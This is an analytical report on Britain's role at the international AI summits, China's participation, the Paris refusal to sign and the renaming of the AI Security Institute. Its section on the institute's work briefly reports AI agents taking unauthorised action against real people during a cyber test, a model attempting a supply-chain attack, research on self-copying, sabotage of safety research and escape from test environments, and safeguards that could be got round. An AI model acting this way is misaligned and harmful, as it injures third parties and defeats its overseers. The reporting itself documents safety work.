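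China's role on the second day is less clear. Britain had planned two parallel meetings. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met ministers from other countries. Forrest and Devlin had reported a week earlier that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) did not include China among the governments expected in Sunak's session. Journalists at Bletchley saw no sign of Wu that day, but on 3 November his ministry said that he had been there, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023).

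Accounts differ on which meeting Wu attended. The Reuters report places him at a ministerial meeting, while *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places him in the leaders' closed sessions and treats his presence as notable. Donelan's ministerial meeting would fit his rank better. He was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. Reuters suggested that protocol might explain some of this, because Wu was junior to the others. In June the whole summit had been described as being for like-minded countries, but that description now applied to its second day. Reuters quoted Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, who had said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join".

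### The declaration and the testing plan

China accepted more about the dangers of AI in the Bletchley Declaration than its critics might have expected. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing, and resolved to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier safety. Drexel observed that people in China voiced concern about advanced AI less often than people in the West did. China's signature was therefore useful as a public record that foreign officials could later quote to Beijing.

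However, the declaration committed governments to very little action. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a short text, and one of these qualifies the promise to act on frontier risks. Governments could classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. They set no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release and created no body to monitor compliance. The text does not mention chips, military AI or national security, the subjects on which the United States and China were most openly in conflict. It is hard to see how a government could have broken this agreement, although Truss had warned that China would not abide by what it signed.

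Some of the wording was close to what the Chinese delegation was asking for. The signatories noted the importance of bridging the digital divide and welcomed policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity. Chinese negotiators may have obtained this language, but Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were also at the summit and had at least as much reason to want it.

The testing plan came a day later and went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union agreed with ten companies to work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The countries were Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and none was Chinese. Governments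 planned to exchange staff, develop common methods and, where safe, share results with other countries where companies would deploy the models.

This plan was also voluntary, but it gave officials specific work to do together and a way to examine unreleased systems. Britain launched AISI as its contribution to the plan, which gave the institute its role.

Eighteen of the countries that signed the declaration, including India and Brazil, stayed outside the testing plan, so its organisers cannot have had only China in mind. China's absence still mattered most, because it was the leading AI power after the United States and two of its largest developers were at the summit. Without those developers, the testing scheme could show participating governments what American models were able to do, but not what Chinese models were.

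It is uncertain whether Britain left China out of the plan or China refused to join. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the plan. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the plan as an agreement among "like-minded governments and AI companies". Together with the earlier reports about the second day, this makes it more likely that Britain left China out deliberately.

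Sunak also said the plan was possible because he and Harris had decided that Britain and the United States would each set up a safety institute. When Britain brought China into the summit, it was thus already working more closely with the United States than with anyone else there. China knew about this relationship when it signed the declaration, though perhaps not about every detail of the plan. This is evidence against the view that closeness to the United States was enough on its own to end Britain's usefulness to China.

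China did join one continuing effort, Bengio's scientific report. Every country at Bletchley agreed to support the report, and Sunak said each had committed to nominate experts to advise on it. That gave Chinese specialists a reason to stay in contact with a project Britain had started.

### Seoul

China returned for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes China's government and academy of sciences, as well as Concordia AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended in person and joined the second day's discussions on safety, which covered areas for collaboration before the Paris summit.

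On the first day of the Seoul summit, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley agreed to a declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the group announced its ambition to form an international network "among key partners" and referred to the testing plan. Members would share information about models and build evaluations together, with proper attention to research security. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, the Americans planned to convene the safety institutes in San Francisco later that year. China was not among the governments that launched the network, which was turning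 the inner group from Bletchley into a standing arrangement.

The ministers' statement on the second day is better evidence about China's own choices because many more countries signed it. The 27 signatory countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as the point at which a model could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

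China was the only government on Britain's list of participants that did not sign the statement. India, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so support extended beyond Western allies. The British press release did not mention the missing signature and said that Britain looked forward to continued engagement with China.

Beijing may have disliked the idea of common thresholds, which could one day become a standard for judging Chinese models. It may equally have objected to endorsing the work of a group that had excluded it the day before. The commitments companies made at Seoul are slight evidence against the first explanation. Sixteen AI firms, at least one of them Chinese, promised to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks and, according to Donelan, to set risk levels above which they would not release a model. A Chinese company would probably not have made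 such a promise if Beijing found the whole subject unacceptable.

| Text | Date | Governments that joined | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Support for the scientific report | 2 November 2023 | All those at Bletchley | Agreed |
| Plan for testing companies' models | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Did not join |
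| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Joined the talks, did not sign |

### A real opening, or the outer room

On the last day at Bletchley, Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". Independent observers were also fairly positive. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* described the results as limited in focus but near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks before. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) still thought that inviting China had been politically difficult but correct.

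Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall and Gordon that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without improving their relations in general, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. This gave a reason to think that China's participation could produce results. Drexel doubted that it could. He said that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI, and that American diplomats complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change.

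Bletchley did well on attendance, the easiest of the four tests. The United States and China both came, Wu appeared beside an American cabinet member, and China returned six months later, when the novelty had gone. China signed one general text but not a more specific one. Between meetings, it had a part in the scientific report but took no part in the testing plan or the network of institutes, where officials would work together most often.

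There is little sign that the Bletchley summit changed the position of either the United States or China. The United States had just tightened its chip controls and did not relax them. China was probably already coming to accept that AI poses catastrophic risks, and the summit gave it an occasion to say so. It had launched its own governance initiative two weeks earlier, and Andrew Yao, one of its most famous computer scientists, had put his name to a paper on 26 October calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that the Chinese co-authors had cleared the paper with officials beforehand. The clearest change was Britain's decision to drop its plan for a summit of like-minded countries.

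Britain admitted China to the summits but kept it out of most of the closer work, with the scientific report as the main exception. This was partly deliberate. Sunak needed the United States, the companies and his own MPs to accept China's presence, and he might have got no Chinese signature at all if he had insisted on including Beijing in the testing of American models. A limited role can also grow if the host keeps inviting a country back. Only six months had passed by the Seoul summit, where Chinese officials were still discussing future collaboration.

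China did not sign the Seoul statement, nine months before the Paris summit, when Sunak and Biden were still in office. This weakens the argument of critics who blame Britain's later alignment with Washington for the loss of China. China then signed in Paris, where the text was again general and Britain was not the host. Three summits are too few to establish a pattern, but these are consistent with the idea that Beijing readily signs broad principles and is warier of common technical limits, whichever country hosts.

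## Why Britain did not sign in Paris

China signed the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, and Britain and the United States refused. The British government said it had its own reasons, and its complaints about the text had some merit. But ministers never said publicly which words they had wanted changed, and a year later Britain signed another very general declaration in New Delhi, as did the United States. The most likely explanation is that a government already moving towards lighter regulation had little to gain from the Paris statement, and that the American refusal made signing look damaging.

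### What the statement contained and who signed it

The French presidency released the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on the last day of the summit. It sets out six priorities: widening access to AI; keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; steering AI towards good effects on jobs; making AI sustainable; and coordinating international governance better.

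Most of the practical measures were optional or already under way. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency as a partner, and saw a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly had already endorsed in its Global Digital Compact.

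The three-sentence paragraph on safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promises more work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the "catastrophic" harm that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley. The statement as a whole does not use the word "regulation", and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI.

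Counts of the signatories published at the time range from 57 to 61, mostly because people counted different things. The Élysée's list has 73 entries, which cover 57 states. The other entries include the UN, the company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a duplicate of Estonia. A copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia, making 58 states, and also lists the European Union and the African Union Commission. Several news organisations reported this total of 60 as 60 countries.

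Of the ten countries in the Bletchley testing plan, all but Britain and the United States signed in Paris, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Many close American allies therefore found the text acceptable.

Britain did sign other documents at the summit. It joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025). France leads the coalition with the UN Environment Programme and the UN's International Telecommunication Union, bringing together governments, companies and researchers to reduce AI's environmental impact. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, later told Parliament that Britain had also signed an agreement on AI's effects on the workforce.

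### The government's reasons

Downing Street said the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" and the challenge AI poses to it. A spokesman also said more broadly that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He denied any link with the American decision, saying "This isn't about the US."

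Other ministers kept to this account. Clark told reporters there were parts of the agreement "that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) of MLex, a regulatory news service. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports that the next morning Alex Norris, the communities minister, answered "No" when Sky News asked whether Britain had sided with Washington. He said the government had based its decision on what was best for the British people.

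Parliament asked several times for more detail. One member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to propose amendments to the declaration. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the two complaints on 26 February and did not mention amendments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page of republished parliamentary records. Clark gave a little more detail on 7 March, according to Parallel Parliament, saying that Britain had "worked hard" to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part.

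On 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked Vallance which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a different peer who had asked why Britain had not signed, and repeated the two complaints from February in almost the same words. The government's explanation was consistent over those five months, but no minister identified a sentence it objected to in any of these answers.

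Downing Street's least convincing claim, made by a spokesperson on the Tuesday, was that officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position" on the declaration. American objections were already public. On the Monday Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had told Politico that Britain was "in negotiations" over the text and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Kyle was also in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance spoke on the Tuesday morning. The claim might be true in the narrow sense that Washington had not formally told London what it would do or why, but it is very hard to believe that British officials had no idea.

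### Where Vance's objections differed from Britain's

The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign, so Vance's speech is the best guide to them. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", with the United States as the partner of choice for other countries, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would pursue AI growth that created jobs for American workers. He added that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and complained about the cost of complying with EU law.

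Vance then referred to China without naming it, while its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. He said that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term" and gave cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples, according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

News organisations reported that American officials disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the Paris statement. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that some people might see the call for inclusive AI that follows international frameworks as ideological bias, and that sustainability might conflict with the energy investment Vance wanted. They also found common ground between Vance and the statement. Vance worried that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, and the statement warned against market concentration.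 Both favoured AI that helps workers.

Britain and the United States both spoke of "opportunity" and security, but Britain said that the declaration did too little on governance, whereas Vance feared that governments would intervene too much. The Law Gazette, a newspaper for lawyers, wrote that the two had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". If France had rewritten the text to give Britain more clarity on global governance, the Americans would probably have liked it even less.

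Britain and the United States were closer on security. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, suggested that Britain's complaint, like Vance's speech, may have been partly a veiled warning about China. No British minister said so. If it was such a warning, the French and Indian hosts could hardly have satisfied Britain on that point without losing China's signature.

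### Four summits compared

The table covers the main declarations at each of the four summits.

| Text | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
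| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The New Delhi Declaration brought Britain, the United States and China back together as three of its 88 original backers, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026). Its seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the signatories called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" but made no concrete commitments, and that the initiatives they highlighted were voluntary. The Trump administration, which had refused to sign in Paris, could evidently accept a summit declaration if the wording suited it.

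Britain made the same choice as the United States at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, under two presidents and two prime ministers, but this is not strong evidence of deference. Britain was a host at Bletchley and Seoul, so it was expected to sign there, and the Biden administration shared its interest in frontier risks. The United States refused only in Paris, so that was Britain's only chance to show that it was willing to sign without the Americans. One case is not enough to tell whether Britain was following the United States or agreed with it.

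Britain's record across four summits rules out some simpler explanations for its refusal to sign in Paris. It did not give up on summit declarations afterwards, and it had no objection to signing beside China. Australia, Canada and Japan had signed the same texts as Britain and the United States at Bletchley and Seoul, and then signed in Paris without either of them. A close ally could therefore differ from Washington on this, so if Britain followed the United States, it did so by choice.

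### Deference to Washington

Britain acted as one would expect if it was following the United States. It kept its options open until the American view was clear, explained its decision vaguely, and made other friendly gestures towards Washington at about the same time. It also signed the next declaration that Washington accepted.

The timing suggests that American objections may have influenced Britain. All the EU's member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Britain was still negotiating four days later, when the American objections were already public. But late bargaining is normal at summits, and Britain might have held out just as long for its own reasons.

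Britain had good reasons to avoid annoying the Trump administration that week. The administration had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, including British exports. Britain did not plan to retaliate immediately, because it wanted to stay on good terms with the administration while moving closer to the EU, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

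An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian, "I think we have little strategic room but to be downstream of US." The MP was worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI might stop giving the AI Safety Institute their latest models because Trump was becoming more "hands-off", and thought Britain should build up its ability to regulate rather than keep pushing for regulation. A government source told the same newspaper that Britain was not trying to curry favour. The MP's remark is evidence of how some in the governing party saw Britain's position, but it does not explain how ministers reached the decision. None of these reports mentions an American request.

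Britain joined a French-led coalition with "sustainable" in its name, although Trump's officials reportedly disliked the word, so it was not simply copying American positions. Tariffs alone do not explain Britain's decision not to sign, because the EU faced the same ones and signed. If ministers deferred to Washington, they did so selectively, avoiding the one document that the world's press was certain to describe as an American defeat or a transatlantic split.

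### A real objection to the text

The official explanation deserves more credit than it received at the time. People who wanted stronger safety rules were also disappointed in the statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called its promise to achieve safety through an open and inclusive process "completely meaningless" (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits (Computer Weekly, *AI Action Summit*). The Paris text did not mention the shared risk thresholds that ministers had agreed at Seoul to develop.

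Last-minute changes to the statement give some support to Britain's complaint about governance. A version dated 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is nearly identical to the final one. The main difference is that participants in the earlier version had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final version they only take note of discussions in various international forums. This change removed one of the few passages that might have clarified who was responsible for what.

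Even if the declaration was weak, Britain could have signed it and said publicly that it wanted more, as governments often do. Michael Birtwistle, Marcus's colleague at the Ada Lovelace Institute, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

Britain's complaint about national security is weaker than its complaint about governance. The Bletchley Declaration had also left out national security, and the Paris footnote on civil uses said it followed the approach of earlier summits. Britain could have sought a separate security agreement, like the Bletchley testing plan. However, the Paris text dropped Bletchley's references to cyber-attacks and biotechnology, so Britain could reasonably regard it as a step backwards.

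Later events also count against the official explanation. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that Britain had "led on" the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). These were the main steps on global governance in the Paris statement, so Britain cannot have objected to them in principle, although it might have thought the statement vague about how they would fit with other bodies. Britain also signed the Indian text in New Delhi despite its lack of concrete commitments, so the same lack should not have been enough to keep it from signing in Paris, though ministers may have preferred the Indian text's treatment of security.

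### Growth at home and the delayed AI bill

Critch and Luke look for the cause in British politics. They describe Britain as following the United States in the introduction to their article, but they argue that this account is too convenient. Starmer's government had made economic growth its "number one mission". Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, treated light regulation as a competitive advantage over stricter jurisdictions. Ministers had also told regulators to do more for growth, forced out the chair of the competition authority and appointed a replacement close to the technology industry. On this view, Britain refused to sign in Paris because of a policy that the government would have followed whoever was in the White House.

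If Critch and Luke are right, Britain would have been backing away from AI regulation before Trump returned, and would not have hurried back to it when Washington became more interested. The best test is the AI bill, which Labour had promised would bind the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers first dropped it in July 2024, six months before Trump took office and before anyone knew he would win, so they cannot have done it as a favour to his administration.

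The reasons for the later delays are less clear. In November 2024 Kyle said that he would legislate within a year, mainly to make companies' voluntary agreements on government testing legally binding. By February 2025 unnamed Labour sources were telling The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, then said that her committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Musk, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). The committee's question shows that MPs took the suspicion seriously, but it does not confirm it.

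Ministers described the delay as time needed for drafting. Vallance told the Lords in April 2025 that the government was refining its proposals and would start a consultation later that year, focusing on cutting-edge systems that no existing regulator covers. Kyle then delayed the bill by at least another year so that it could also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor. Twycross wrote in July that any legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". That could be an ordinary wish for compatible rules, or a polite way of saying that Britain would not move far ahead of the United States. By November the government could not say when a consultation would begin, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

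The legislative programme of May 2026 still had no AI bill, but instead had a "regulating for growth" bill that would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules. The American position had changed by 4 June, when peers debating the subject said that Trump had just ordered a review of new frontier models before release, though they disagreed about whether companies had to take part. Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked Baroness Lloyd why the government had dropped its original commitment. She replied, without mentioning the United States, that AI has too many uses for a single approach and that existing regulators understand their own sectors.

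This fits a domestic explanation better than deference to the United States, since doing nothing no longer matched the American position. But it is an early test, because Trump's order was only days old and a government takes months to prepare a bill.

Growth policy also does not easily explain why Britain refused to sign in Paris. The statement would have imposed no rules on British companies, and one of its priorities was to make innovation thrive. A government interested only in investment could have signed it without harming that interest, and Britain did sign in New Delhi a year later. The difference in Paris was that the United States had refused. If the United States had signed, Britain would probably have done so too and kept its reservations private. Britain's own turn away from regulation made the statement easy to do without, and ministers could truthfully point to weaknesses in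 the text. Governments in Beijing and elsewhere could not tell how much each of these reasons mattered. The British government could have helped them by publishing the wording it had asked France to accept.

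## What changed when the safety institute became a security institute

AISI's research changed little after Peter Kyle renamed it in February 2025. It gave up any role on bias and took on more work on crime, but it kept studying the misuse of AI and the danger that humans lose control of it. It has tested Chinese models since then, but has never announced a partnership with a Chinese body. The renaming therefore probably did little direct harm to Britain's ability to bring China into talks on AI, though it added to the signs that ministers were leaning towards Washington.

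### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

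The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic that had little to do with AISI's remit. Another team, the Sovereign AI unit, had arranged it, and it was mostly about using AI in public services and scientific research.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he explained this in a letter to Chi Onwurah of the Commons technology committee, saying that other parts of his department would deal with bias and that AISI would continue to work with other parts of government, including the national security community (Kyle, 2025). He described the collaboration with the defence laboratory in the present tense, so it may have been less new than the announcement implied.

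He also kept loss of control within the remit. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In Munich, Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

Kyle's claim of continuity does not fit Sunak's promise in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But it fits the institute's published work fairly well, because bias, which Kyle formally dropped, was never prominent there. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts, has no title or summary about bias from the year before the renaming, although some of the posts may have touched on it.

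Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that ignoring bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was worried about the defence partnership. She feared that superficial testing would pass AI systems as safe before they were fit for military use, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. Bhatti thought, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, that the institute already paid too much attention to risk and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people use AI.

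Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact came closest to addressing Britain's role as a convener when he said the change undermined its ability to "lead the global conversation". But he was referring to ethics and transparency, and the network of institutes that Britain now coordinates has not shrunk since.

### The work before and after

The table sets some of AISI's dated posts from before the renaming beside later ones on similar subjects.

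| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | May 2024: tests of leading models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities | April 2026: tests of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | August 2024: plans for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
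| Effects on people | September 2024: whether people want AI to seem human | December 2025: how AI models persuade people |
| Crime | No separate work listed | December 2025: AI-made images of child sexual abuse |

Less than a month after Kyle's speech, AISI published its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". That spring it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without human help. Later it studied whether models would sabotage safety research and whether AI agents could break out of the closed environments where researchers test them.

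By 2026 loss of control had become a practical problem for the institute itself. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, and on 23 October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that the target relies on.

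AISI's main new area of work was crime. It also continued research that few people would call security work. It studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and ran a pilot study on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks.

These posts include only what AISI chose to publish, and it keeps much of its research private. They also don't show how many people worked on each subject. Ministers still described the remit broadly. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd included "risks from autonomous systems" in her description of the AI Security Institute to Parliament, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models through voluntary arrangements with developers, according to Parallel Parliament. In its first report on trends in frontier AI, AISI found that people could still get round the safeguards of every model it had tested, according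 to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

Official staff figures are sparse. AISI said in May 2024 that it had more than 30 technical researchers. Two years later it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The 2024 figure counts only technical researchers, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they make it unlikely that the government was winding the institute down. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The Star does not say what period the £360 million covers, and it may be several years, but the gap is still very large.

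The later break-up of the technology department worried some peers more than the new name had. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI could keep up its momentum, according to Computer Weekly. The institute still has the prime minister's attention. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

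### The American institute changed its name later

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the US institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025. Britain had renamed its own institute almost four months earlier, so it cannot have copied the US decision.

Britain may have renamed its institute in anticipation of what the Americans wanted. Shortly before Kyle's speech, the American news site Axios reported the British plan and connected it with JD Vance's remark in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Some members of Congress were already trying to drop the word "safety" from the American institute's name. A bill that passed a House committee in 2024 would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

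Kyle's promise that AISI was not looking into freedom of speech must also have been welcome in Washington, where the new administration was complaining about censorship. But a government rarely arranges a new name, a new team and a defence partnership in three days, so Vance's speech probably did not cause the change. Kyle's explanation was that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. The timing is consistent both with that and with a wish to please an administration that had been in office for almost four weeks, so it is unclear from the dates which mattered more.

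There is also little sign that Britain influenced the American change, which had plenty of domestic causes. Eleven days before Lutnick's announcement, for example, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) urged his department to give the American institute a larger role in confronting China's progress in AI.

The two institutes also received different instructions. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would examine "adversary" AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. It would defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the statement did not mention loss of control. Kyle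 gave AISI no such commercial tasks and told it to test models wherever they came from.

Americans disagreed about how much the change to their own institute meant. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The tasks in Lutnick's statement support Carvao's view of the institute's priorities, although CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities.

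Chinese officials therefore had more to object to in CAISI's instructions than in AISI's. But the two institutes work closely together, so the difference between their mandates may not matter much to Beijing. The institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, when both were still safety institutes, and the Technology Prosperity Deal later provided for further cooperation between them.

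### A network without China

The network of institutes that governments had planned at Seoul began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the statement of intent at Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed it but are not members in their own right.

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other members were content for Britain to coordinate their work ten months after AISI's own renaming. Most are close partners, so this is only modest evidence that Britain can bring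 countries together, but it counts against the idea that the new name had damaged AISI's standing among its peers.

The network had finished its first guidance for independent evaluators by the time it met in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper records. None of the advice is especially political, and Chinese researchers can read it as easily as anyone else.

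When the network started, China had no single institute to represent it. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* listed five organisations that might match different functions of the British and American institutes, including a government think tank for evaluations and a national committee for standards. In February 2025, several leading Chinese institutions launched a joint counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

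The lack of a counterpart institute therefore does not explain why China is still outside the network. But the network has kept the same ten members throughout, and India, which also has its own institute, is outside too. China may not have asked to join, the members may not want it, or both may be true.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA partly to the Bletchley summit and the first British and American institutes. Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and Bletchley helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy. This is some of the best evidence that Britain's work in 2023 had a lasting effect in China, though Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

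As of mid-2025, CnAISDA existed mostly to represent China abroad and advise its government. Some of its member institutions tested models, including whether the models could help people make dangerous chemicals, but CnAISDA itself did not. AISI would probably have to approach those institutions directly to compare methods.

### Contacts with Chinese bodies, and tests of Chinese models

AISI has announced partnerships with institutes in the United States, France, Canada and Australia, and the British and German governments have issued a joint statement on AI safety. No Chinese organisation appears as a partner in the titles or summaries of AISI's posts between February 2024 and October 2026. The closest AISI came to joint work with China was the International AI Safety Report, which China had agreed to support. AISI coordinated the report's interim edition in 2024.

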